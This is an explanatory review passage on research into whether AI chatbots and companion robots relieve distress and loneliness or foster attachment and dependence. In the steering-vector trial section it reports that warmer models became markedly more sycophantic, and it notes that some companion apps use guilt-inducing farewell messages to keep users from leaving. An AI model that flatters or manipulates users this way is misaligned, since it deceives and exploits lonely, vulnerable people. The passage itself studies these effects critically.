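Most of these experiments measured feelings within minutes of the conversation. If researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of conversation, these measurements can show whether one kind left people feeling better than another at that moment. That short-term effect may be all that matters to someone who wants to stop shaking before an exam.

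Without a comparison group, an improvement in mood after a conversation is much weaker evidence that the conversation helped. People often start a conversation because they feel bad, and many would feel somewhat better ten minutes later whatever they did. People who start out cheerful have little room to improve. In Quan and colleagues' study, conversations that began in a bad mood ended 1.3 points higher on average, and those that began in a good mood ended 0.1 points lower. The program may have helped people most when they felt bad, but one would expect a similar pattern if it had no effect.

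An immediate rating also cannot show whether the relief lasts. The break-up experiment is unusual because it included a follow-up a week later. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of chatbots, which found short-term improvements in symptoms of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for no more than eight weeks, so the lack of a long-term effect is not firmly established either.

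Two conversations could also bring the same relief but prepare people differently for the next setback. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* includes measures that could detect this. Participants recalled an upsetting everyday event and then had three exchanges with an AI. Afterwards they rated their mood, their confidence in managing their emotions, and how much they felt they needed the AI. A few minutes later they read about another setback and had to cope with it without the AI.

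A lower anger score isn't always better. Li and Shih cite research in which angry people were more willing to confront unfair treatment. If the rebuke was unfair, a chatbot that calmed Joan until she no longer wanted to bring it up would still score well in most of these experiments.

### Whether people prefer the support that helps

Developers often judge replies by asking people which ones they like, so it matters whether people can recognise good support. There was already reason to doubt that they can, because people tend to prefer validation even though strategies aimed at the cause of an emotion seem to change the emotion more.

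Chi and colleagues showed 94 adults some of the Reddit posts with the model's three replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the adults rated all three nearly the same for helpfulness: 2.87 for the friend's replies, 2.78 for the therapist's and 2.73 for the ordinary ones. When asked to look for specific behaviours, most raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. The raters were reading about strangers' problems, so Joan might be better or worse at spotting flattery in a reply about her own manager. The two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, so some of it must be hard for anyone to judge.

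Ratings also depend on what people wanted beforehand. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute chat. Among people assigned the AI, those who had wanted it found it more empathic than those who had not. But when the researchers had a language model score the AI's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups. If Joan gave the chatbot five stars on the evening of the rebuke, that might be partly because she had already decided not to ring her friend.

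## How a companion robot calms or cheers

A chatbot can affect Joan only through what it writes or says. Paro, the robot seal, can't hold a conversation, so it has to comfort people in other ways. It is soft and fairly heavy, it moves when they stroke it, and it gives them something to look after or talk about. A soft toy shares some of these features, so it isn't obvious how much of the comfort depends on Paro being a robot.

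### How Paro responds to people

Paro is 57 centimetres long and weighs 2.55 kilograms, about as much as a small newborn. It has twelve touch sensors across its body, touch-sensitive whiskers and three microphones. When someone strokes it, it may move its tail and flippers, tilt its head or close its eyes. It can't crawl, so it stays where someone puts it.

Paro does not always respond to the same touch in the same way. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of research on robots and similar devices in care, explains that Paro's software includes a basic model of emotions, with states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness. Paro can also learn to respond to a name. If a care home resident calls it Snowy every afternoon, it may start to react to that name.

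Other robot pets are much simpler. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction* describes a robot kitten from the brand Joy for All that does not learn and has a single sensor plate under the fur on its back. When someone touches the plate, the kitten purrs, meows and moves its front paws, then stops after a few moments unless the person keeps stroking.

### Touch and movement

Touch can calm people, but the effect depends on whom or what they touch. *Interaction Matters* (Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek, 2022) cites experiments in which holding a partner's hand relieved pain more than holding a stranger's hand or an object.

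The evidence that stroking animals calms people is weaker than one might expect. *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction*, a 2020 review, describes several experiments in which reading quietly usually calmed people about as much as stroking a dog did. Animals did better in an experiment in which researchers showed 58 people a tarantula and told them they might have to hold it. People who then stroked a live rabbit or turtle were less anxious than those who simply waited, but people who stroked a toy one were not. The turtle's shell worked as well as the rabbit's fur, so softness does not seem to explain the effect.

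Objects that do not move have helped in other experiments, though not consistently. Hugvie is a roughly human-shaped cushion that holds a mobile phone. In one study, 18 women talked to a stranger by phone for 15 minutes. Those who hugged the cushion had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than the others, but did not report feeling calmer. A similar study of 29 older people found less anxiety with the cushion but no difference in cortisol.

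A robot's movement seems to add to its calming effect. The review also describes the Haptic Creature, a furry robot that 38 people held on their laps. When it simulated an animal's breathing, they felt less anxious and had slower heartbeats than when it was switched off. Their hearts still appeared to beat faster than when they sat alone without it, so the calming effect was clearer in their feelings than in their bodies.

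Geva and colleagues tested the same question with Paro. They applied heat to the forearms of 60 healthy young adults, first without Paro and then while each person touched it. Half of the participants touched Paro switched on. The others touched it switched off, and the researchers did not tell them that it was a robot. Ratings of mild pain fell by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale when Paro was on and by only 0.2 when it was off. Ratings of strong pain fell by about the same amount in both groups. Stress fell significantly only in the group with the working robot, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

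Paro's movements may have distracted people from mild pain but not from strong pain. Strong pain did fall, but this doesn't show that touching a still object helps, because everyone felt the heat without Paro first and may have been getting used to it.

### Something to look after

*A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support* describes Purrble, a small furry device that the user comforts. Purrble has no screen, artificial intelligence or internet connection. It starts out "anxious", with vibrations that imitate a rapid heartbeat and slow as the user strokes or holds it. Its designers based the design on Gross's process model. Soothing Purrble draws the user's attention away from their own distress, and the gentle touch is meant to calm their body.

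Purrble therefore lets people pretend to regulate someone else's emotion. Some young users explained the benefit much as its designers do. In *Investigating the Feasibility, Acceptability, and Appropriation of a Socially Assistive Robot*, one user valued "having something outside of yourself to focus on", and another described concentrating so hard on calming Purrble that their own anxiety went away.

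A 2026 trial, *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people*, supports these accounts. All 153 participants, young people who had thoughts of self-harm, received a safety plan, and a random half also received a Purrble. At follow-up, the Purrble group reported fewer difficulties with regulating their emotions, a moderate effect by the usual conventions. The other group was given no object to hold, so the trial cannot show whether the heartbeat and the caretaking helped or whether a teddy bear would have done as well. Participants also knew whether they had received a Purrble, which may have influenced their answers.

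Looking after something can also give a day some structure. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* cites research on pet owners with chronic diseases, who fed and held their animals and arranged their days around them. This routine often led to exercise and social events. Most Australian care homes do not let residents keep pets. A robot needs much less care than a dog, but it can still be brought out at a regular time. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), staff at Japanese group homes brought out the robot, PARO, for an hour between lunch and the afternoon snack, announcing "PARO is here".

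Paro, a robotic seal, was placed on the central table of the day room, with one robot for every four or five participants. Two residents who have little to say to each other can both talk about the seal. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises an earlier analysis by Ong and colleagues that pooled trials of Paro, other robots and lifelike dolls in dementia care. Social interaction improved by about half a standard deviation, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true effect might be close to zero.

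### Paro compared with the same toy switched off

The most informative trial of Paro is *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. The researchers assigned whole homes at random so that residents in one group would not come across another group's activity. In nine homes, 138 residents received a working Paro; in ten, 140 received a Paro with its robotic functions disabled; and in the other nine, 137 had only their usual care.

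Residents in the first two groups each had the seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. A research assistant introduced it with the same short script each time, then left them to do as they liked. On average, they received about 25 of the 30 planned sessions. The researchers filmed residents before and during selected sessions, and trained coders measured how long each person showed particular emotions or behaviour. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about agitation, which includes restless, aggressive and disruptive behaviour.

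The table gives the differences over the ten weeks. The numbers are in standard deviations, and all but the first are small.

| Outcome | Working Paro compared with switched-off Paro | Working Paro compared with usual care | Switched-off Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Positive talk involving the seal | More (0.29) | Does not apply | Does not apply |
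| Visible pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | Less (0.18) | Less (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation on staff questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The working robot was clearly better than the switched-off version at holding people's attention. Its advantage in how people felt is much less certain. The working robot increased pleasure compared with usual care and the switched-off version did not, but that doesn't mean the two versions differed. When Moyle and colleagues compared them directly, the estimate favoured the working robot, but the margin of error included no difference.

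Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that, compared with usual care, the switched-off seal produced a little under a third of the working robot's gain in pleasure and about three-fifths of its reduction in agitation. It did slightly better than the working robot on neutral expressions. These fractions are very rough, but they suggest movement matters more for cheering people up than for calming them.

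Part of the extra pleasure also seems to have come from novelty. In the first week, residents with the working robot showed more pleasure than those with the switched-off one, by 0.59 standard deviations. By the fifth week there was no longer a clear difference, because pleasure had fallen in the first group and risen in the second. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found almost no lasting effects of either robot.

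A few residents became angry during the sessions with the working robot. In the videos, this seemed to happen because Paro interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or the research assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues attribute the increase in anger to a small group, but acknowledge that it may be a side effect of Paro.

A light, cheap teddy bear might comfort people less than the switched-off Paro, which had the same fur and face as the working one and was as heavy as a baby. Residents who had only usual care also had no research assistant visiting them three times a week, as the others did, and a short visit from a friendly person might have improved their afternoons even without a Paro.

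Moyle and colleagues conclude that a care home with little money could use a soft toy animal. That seems right if the aim is to calm someone. But the robot was better at getting residents to look at it and talk to it, which may be worthwhile in itself for a resident who spends most of the afternoon asleep or staring ahead.

### Later trials and reviews

The newest large review is less encouraging than many of the studies it covers. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including older people with dementia, children with autism and children in hospital. They could combine results from 20 of the trials. The averages favoured robots on all seven kinds of outcome, but only the result for the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia was statistically significant. That result stopped being significant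 in five of six reanalyses that each left out one trial.

Kim and Jeon found an average benefit for agitation of about a third of a standard deviation, close to the 0.38 that Ong and colleagues had found and counted as a significant improvement. Kim and Jeon combined only four trials and used a method that guards against false positives when trials are few. Robots may well reduce agitation a little, but the trials are too few and too varied to be confident. The average benefit was 0.20 for depression and 0.15 for quality of life.

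Some trials found no clear benefit, or a worse outcome with a robot. Pollak and colleagues detected no clear effect on depression, stress or frailty in a trial with 220 older people. When Kitt and colleagues put healthy children through a stressful task, positive feelings fell further in the children with a robot than in the other children. The largest benefit for people with dementia was found in a four-month trial of Joy for All pets in care homes, where symptoms improved by about one standard deviation. If that result is confirmed, Paro's more elaborate sensors may not be necessary.

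Kim and Jeon used only the comparison with usual care from the Australian trial, so their averages provide little evidence about whether a soft toy would do as well. They rated none of the 34 trials as having a low risk of bias, partly because people and the staff who look after them can usually tell whether they have a robot.

This problem affects the trial by Inoue and colleagues, who tested whether more time with Paro helps. They assigned six group homes to one or three hours a week for a month, and staff rated the 85 residents who completed it. Residents' symptoms improved somewhat more with three hours, but the difference was not statistically significant. The burden staff felt did fall significantly more with three hours. But staff in that group had reported a much lighter burden to begin with, and they knew how often Paro came. Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, was one of the researchers.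 Every home had Paro, so the trial cannot show how the residents would have fared without it. The pandemic ended the trial early, in March 2020, with far fewer residents than planned.

Only two of the 34 trials took place in the community or at home. In many of the others, someone brought the robot at an arranged time and then took it away, so those trials can't show whether people would keep using a robot they owned. The fading pleasure in the Australian trial suggests that some would stop.

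### Talking to a robot

Other social robots help mainly by getting people to talk. Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, tried this with unpaid caregivers of ill or disabled friends and relatives. These caregivers are often lonely, and many hide their worries from the person they care for.

The researchers scheduled ten video calls over five weeks between each caregiver and the humanoid robot Pepper. Each call lasted five to ten minutes, and Pepper asked three questions about everyday subjects such as work, social life or health. The caregivers learned only afterwards that an experimenter sitting behind the robot had chosen its questions and remarks from a prewritten set. Of the 40 people recruited, 34 completed the study.

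The caregivers' typical answer grew from about 50 words in the first call to about 110 in the tenth. Their mood was about a third of a point better after a call than before it, on a seven-point scale, but it did not improve from week to week. Loneliness fell by roughly half a point over the ten calls. Stress also fell, although it was lowest halfway through. The burden they felt from caregiving did not change.

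Laban and colleagues also asked about nine ways of coping. By the end, the caregivers reported more acceptance and positive reappraisal of their situation, and less blaming of other people. The other six, including rumination and self-blame, showed no clear change. The three improvements were small, about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and none would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing nine things at once.

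The study's bigger weakness is that it had no comparison group. Five weeks of regular calls with anyone, or of answering the same questions in a diary, might have helped as much. Laban and colleagues point out that Pepper's limited replies leave two explanations open. The caregivers may have found the replies comforting, or they may have benefited simply from putting their lives into words, the response-independent process that Zaki and Williams described. The study also provides little evidence about what a robot's body adds, because the caregivers saw Pepper only on a screen and could not touch it.

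Laban, Chiang and Gunes (2025), in *What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed*, analysed conversations with a physically present robot that generated its replies with GPT-3.5, a language model that is now very old. Over five sessions, the robot asked 21 students about good and bad experiences and helped them reinterpret the emotional ones. Their loneliness fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and their stress fell by less than half as much. This study had no comparison group either.

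A program sorted the students' 560 answers into six topics. Lonelier students talked more about friendship and memorable times with others, while less lonely students talked more about personal development and academic plans. The researchers suggest that someone who keeps bringing up friendship may be missing it. If so, a robot that responded as though they were describing a happy social life would misjudge what they needed.

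That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis treated the 560 answers as independent, although they came from only 21 people, so a few lonely and talkative students could have produced the pattern. The robot's questions also influenced what the students talked about.

### Whether robots should answer a need for company

Many people object to giving robots to lonely people because they think lonely people need other people. A resident might want somebody who remembers her husband, or who notices that she has stopped eating. Paro can do neither, however much she enjoys having it on her lap.

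Another worry is that staff will leave a resident alone for longer if Paro keeps her quiet, and that the manager may even decide the home needs fewer staff. In a trial in a country short of care workers, Inoue and colleagues tested whether Paro works with very little help from staff, and the clearest benefit they found was to the staff. Residents benefit too if staff spend the extra time with them, but a manager could use the same finding to justify a smaller night shift.

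Defenders of care robots reply that critics compare the robots with human company, which many people do not have and would not gain if the robots were taken away. In the Australian trial, residents were mostly sitting, lying down, asleep or walking about aimlessly when nobody had brought them Paro, the robotic seal, so for most of them 15 minutes with it did not replace time with a visitor. Caregivers may also rarely get to talk about themselves, because conversation centres on the person who is ill. One young Purrble user said, "I felt like I had a friend and someone who cared for me", and another compared it to the puppy they had always wanted.

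This argument is strong for someone who is alone today, but it answers the worry about staffing less well, because how much company residents have depends partly on what care homes and governments choose to pay for. A home could be right to offer Paro to a woman who has no visitors on Sunday and still be wrong to cancel her Monday singing group because she seems content with the robot.

Moyle and colleagues conclude that Paro should not replace staff time, and Kim and Jeon also want robots to add to human care. Researchers could test whether homes would use them that way by recording how much time staff and relatives spend with residents before and after a robot arrives. The Australian and Japanese trials measured residents' behaviour and the burden on staff, but not the time people spent with residents. The results with the switched-off seal also give homes another option. If a soft toy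 calms a resident nearly as well as a robot, the home could buy the toy and use the money saved to pay somebody to sit with her.

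## What repeated use does to loneliness, attachment and dependence

Suppose Joan talks to the chatbot every evening for a month. She might feel better after most conversations but end the month as lonely as she began it. She might also grow fond of the chatbot, or become anxious whenever the service goes down. Any of these can happen without the others, and people who disagree about repeated use are often citing evidence about different ones.

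### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

| Outcome | What it means | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a session | How good or bad the person feels straight after a conversation | A rating before and after each conversation |
| Loneliness | Feeling short of company or closeness, however many people one sees | A questionnaire on how often one feels, for example, that "I have nobody to talk to" |
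| Attachment | A bond in which a person seeks closeness to the companion, turns to it when upset and misses it | Ratings of closeness, or of sadness when conversations end |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling that one needs the system, and being distressed when separated from it | A questionnaire on needing the chatbot and on distress without it |

People with busy social lives can still feel lonely, so researchers often ask separately how much people see their friends and family. They usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire called the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has long and short versions. Its questions are about a person's life in general, so one pleasant conversation should barely affect the score.

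Attachment and emotional dependence are harder to tell apart, because distress at separation counts towards both. It is normal to miss a friend who moves abroad. Dependence is more worrying when a person feels unable to do without the system but no longer benefits much from it. Some researchers also measure problematic use, which is compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life.

### Relief that does not build up

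The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues. They built a chatbot on GPT-3, an early large language model, and told it to be caring and friendly. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary, the chatbot paused before replying, displayed "Jessie is writing…" and kept the last 40 messages in memory. People felt less lonely after talking to it, by more than they had expected.

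*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. People who used a companion every day for a week kept getting relief, but it did not build up from one session to the next.

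UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a longer trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues. They recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people are lonely, and randomly assigned each to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some students texted a fellow first-year they did not know. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote a single sentence in a journal.

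The students who used Sam reported less negative mood after chatting than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. But when everyone repeated the loneliness questionnaire on day 15, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely, and Sam had done no better than the journal.

Sam's messages also expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because supporting someone else makes them feel that they matter. This is plausible, but the trial did not vary whether students could give support. Students may simply have benefited from knowing one more person on campus, who could say hello after a lecture or introduce them to friends. De Freitas raises a similar possibility. He also points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person, and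 that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatting with Replika to playing word games such as Wordle, a less demanding comparison than texting a peer because the games involved no social contact. The researchers assigned 183 American adults to one activity or the other for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

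After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish than the puzzle group for someone to talk to, for support or for company. The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale, and it was gone by day 21. Talking to Replika may have reminded people that they wanted company, or the puzzles may have distracted the other group from wanting it.

### Why the results differ

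How much a chatbot appears to reduce loneliness depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students who received nothing. As with Purrble, knowing they had received something may have influenced the chatbot users' answers. A comparison group with its own daily task, such as word games or a journal, removes some of the advantage this gives the chatbot.

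Studies without a comparison group provide even weaker evidence. ICT&health's *Social chatbots can alleviate loneliness and social anxiety* describes a Korean study in which people talked to a chatbot more than three times a week and were less lonely after four weeks. As with mood, some of that improvement might have happened without the chatbot. In a Chinese study, 120 severely lonely students were less lonely after using Replika for one, three and five months. The students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

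The studies also measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt at that moment, whereas Li's questionnaire, like Guingrich and Graziano's, covered people's lives more generally. This may explain why a human stranger did no better than a chatbot in De Freitas's experiments but much better in Li's. Li's participants texted the same student for two weeks, which could be the start of a friendship, while De Freitas's talked to the stranger only once.

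With 155 people in two groups, Guingrich and Graziano could also reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so they may have missed a small benefit or harm. Their volunteers came from the general population, and those with friends and a partner would have had less loneliness for a chatbot to relieve than the severely lonely students in China.

The short-term relief seems real, but the better-controlled trials give little reason to expect a chatbot to make an average person less lonely after a few weeks of use. These trials provide less evidence about very isolated people.

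### A year of ordinary use

In trials, researchers tell people what to do, often for ten minutes a day, and few trials last longer than a month. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) instead followed adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for a year without asking them to change anything. The study had 2,149 participants, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, and 26% to 30% of them were using chatbots socially at each of the four surveys.

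Repeated surveys help because they show what came first. Loneliness in summer can't have caused chatbot use in spring. Folk and Dunn tested whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and the reverse, using two measures. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

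The evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier depends on answers to one question, and the broader measure did not confirm it. A bad week can more easily sway the answer to a single question, though that question may also pick up a change in feeling that a broad measure of someone's social life would miss. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

The order of events does not rule out other causes. If Joan's closest friend began to drift away in spring, Joan might immediately start using the chatbot more and become lonelier over the following months, even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Folk made this point to 404 Media when he cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral". He suspects people talk to AI at times when talking to a person would have been more rewarding, and he compares chatbots to "social junk food".

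That comparison would reconcile the experiments with the survey. A conversation could relieve Joan's loneliness at nine o'clock and also keep her from ringing anyone. But nobody in these studies directly observed one conversation replacing another, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Heavy use in a four-week trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to a type of topic: personal matters, impersonal ones such as the history of technology, or whatever the participant liked. They did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so the trial is weaker evidence that heavy use is harmful than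 it may first seem.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice had some advantages over text, but that these faded with heavier use. These results circulated widely, but in the revised version of October 2025 Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The earlier analysis had adjusted for how long people talked, which could have distorted the comparison between the groups because people talked for longer when they used voice.

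In the revised version, participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot still had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. In the first version, they were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their scores from early in the study. The differences were small.

Nobody was randomly assigned to long conversations, so longer conversations could make people lonelier, or loneliness could lead people to talk for longer. Suppose Joan and another woman begin the trial equally lonely, and in the second week Joan falls out with her friend. The quarrel may lead Joan to talk to ChatGPT for longer than the other woman does, and may also leave her lonelier at the end of the month. Adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not remove this difference.

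The random assignment gives a weak hint that extra minutes of use don't do a lot of harm by themselves. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and did not end up detectably worse off. But two minutes is a small difference, and a warmer voice might have had benefits that cancelled out any harm.

"Heavy use" was also fairly modest. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, close to the minimum that Fang and colleagues requested, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper drawing on the same trial and on data from ChatGPT's ordinary users, again linked comparatively intense use, such as that of the top tenth of users, to signs of emotional dependence and less socialising. The pattern is therefore less likely to be limited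 to paid volunteers, but this does not show whether the intense use or these problems came first.

The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it, because every group used it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused these changes.

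### Liking and wanting

Joan might also keep opening the app every evening even though she enjoys it less than she used to. Psychologists who study addiction call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek or continue it "wanting". People usually want more of what they liked, but wanting can continue after liking fades, as when someone keeps scrolling through videos that stopped amusing him an hour ago.

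Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warmer chatbot can cause liking and wanting to diverge. They needed to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship while keeping everything else about it as constant as possible. Written instructions are unreliable for this because a participant can undo them by typing "talk to me like we're close friends". The researchers instead used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal workings.

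A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues assembled thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply was warm and sought a relationship and the other was formal and avoided one. From these they calculated a single list of numbers, *v*. Adding *v* at one layer of the model makes the warm kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the formal kind more likely. If *a* stands for the model's own numbers at that layer, the steered model uses

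*a* + λ*v*

where λ works like a dial. At λ = 0 the model behaves as normal, at +1 it seeks a relationship strongly, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers also used the half-way settings of +0.5 and −0.5. In simulated tests at still stronger settings, requests to change style barely moved the steered model, while models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

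Turning up the warmth dial also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from sycophancy rather than warmth.

The main trial enrolled the 2,028 British adults whom Kirk and colleagues had surveyed about their use of AI. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person's dial setting, whether they discussed emotional and personal topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and, about a month later, answered questions again. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies,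 so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each.

#### Falling appeal and rising distress

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm models fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Participants never rated the warm models as significantly more helpful. A one-day test would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm models a month later.

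The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Those with warm models scored 6 points higher on average. Separation distress rose in every group over the month, by about 2 points a week, and it rose faster with the warm models. But people felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it as the weeks passed, and these feelings also declined faster with the warm models.

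Couples also find each other less exciting after a while, yet may become more attached. Kirk and colleagues argue that the pattern with AI is different, because the sense of mutual understanding should deepen as a relationship matures, but with AI it declines.

However, sadness that something is over is an imperfect measure of wanting. The rise came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. People often feel a little sad at the end of a course or a holiday without craving another. 93% of these participants also said they had enjoyed the study, which paid them.

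Other measures support the conclusion without relying on that question. At the end of the month, people who had talked to warm models said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A single session had no such effect a month later. The researchers also told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Although saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, but did not differ significantly between the warm and cold models overall.

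#### The peak at moderate warmth

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the model was moderately warm (about λ = +0.5) and were lower at the warmest setting (λ = +1). The warmest model was more likely to display emotion or claim to have lived through things. Joan might enjoy a chatbot that remembers her manager's name and jokes about him, but be put off by one that claims its manager humiliated it too.

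The typical model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at a setting of about +0.3. The trial tested five settings, and +0.3 falls between the normal model and the one people became most attached to. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which was already well behind the leading models, so a newer model might hold people's interest for longer.

Participants noticed whether the model remembered them, but surprisingly, this mostly didn't affect how much they liked it or how attached they became. Warmth may have partly substituted for memory, since even people whose model had no memory thought it remembered more when it was warm.

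#### No detectable gain in wellbeing

Warm models put people in a slightly better mood after a conversation than cold ones did, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. To test for lasting effects, Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm and cold models had almost identical effects on both. For emotional health, the margin of error excluded any difference larger than a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is much stronger evidence of no effect than Guingrich and Graziano's smaller trial could provide.

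This is evidence about the effect of warmth, though, not about whether talking to an AI helps, because everyone in the main trial talked to one for a month. To judge whether those conversations helped, Kirk and colleagues had to compare participants with the single-session group. People who had discussed emotional topics all month were no better off than that group, while people who had discussed policy had slightly better emotional health. Within the randomised trial, those who discussed emotions were also slightly worse off than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

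Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something better for them. The results fit this explanation, but the differences are tiny. Talking about one's problems every day might also keep them in mind, as co-rumination does between friends.

### Attachment to a companion

De Freitas thinks that psychologists already have a theory for such bonds. Attachment theory began as an account of infants and the people who look after them, and researchers later extended it to adult relationships. It describes four signs of attachment, all of which De Freitas finds among users of AI companions:

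- **Staying close.** In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to it daily, sometimes for hours, and some kept it open while they worked.
- **Distress at separation.** Users grieve when an update changes or removes a companion.
- **A safe haven.** People turn to the companion for comfort when they are upset, as in the experiments on loneliness.
- **A secure base.** The bond makes someone confident enough to go and do other things, as a toddler explores a playground because her father is on the bench.

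If Joan turns to the chatbot after every bad meeting, it is a safe haven. If knowing that she could talk to it afterwards made her more willing to confront her manager, it would be a secure base. Serving as a secure base would be the strongest sign that attachment to a chatbot is healthy, though De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for this sign is the most tentative. In the six-week study of students, those who used the wellness chatbot also felt more connected to their university, but researchers have rarely compared such effects with those of other kinds of support.

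De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they seem to combine a person's empathy with constant availability and a lack of judgement. Replika users in one of his studies said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, but these were people who had kept using the app. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the AI's settings were chosen at random, also formed milder bonds and on average still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. Some people clearly form strong attachments to companions, but there is little sign that most do.

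A companion may also make the user want to look after it. De Freitas argues that a chatbot that seems hurt or needy triggers the same motive that leads people to comfort a crying child. Some apps appear to exploit this with farewell messages that make leaving feel unkind. He predicts that people who feel responsible for a companion will withdraw more from other people, because they will already be directing their care toward it.

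This seems to conflict with Li's explanation of why texting a peer worked better. Li thinks a chatbot fails to relieve loneliness because users never get to give anything back, whereas De Freitas thinks some companions invite people to give too much. Both could be right, since Sam was designed only to support its users, while a companion app can present a character with troubles of its own. Researchers could test this by giving one group a chatbot that asks for help and another group a chatbot that only offers help, then measuring loneliness and time spent with other people.

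### Whether to call it addiction

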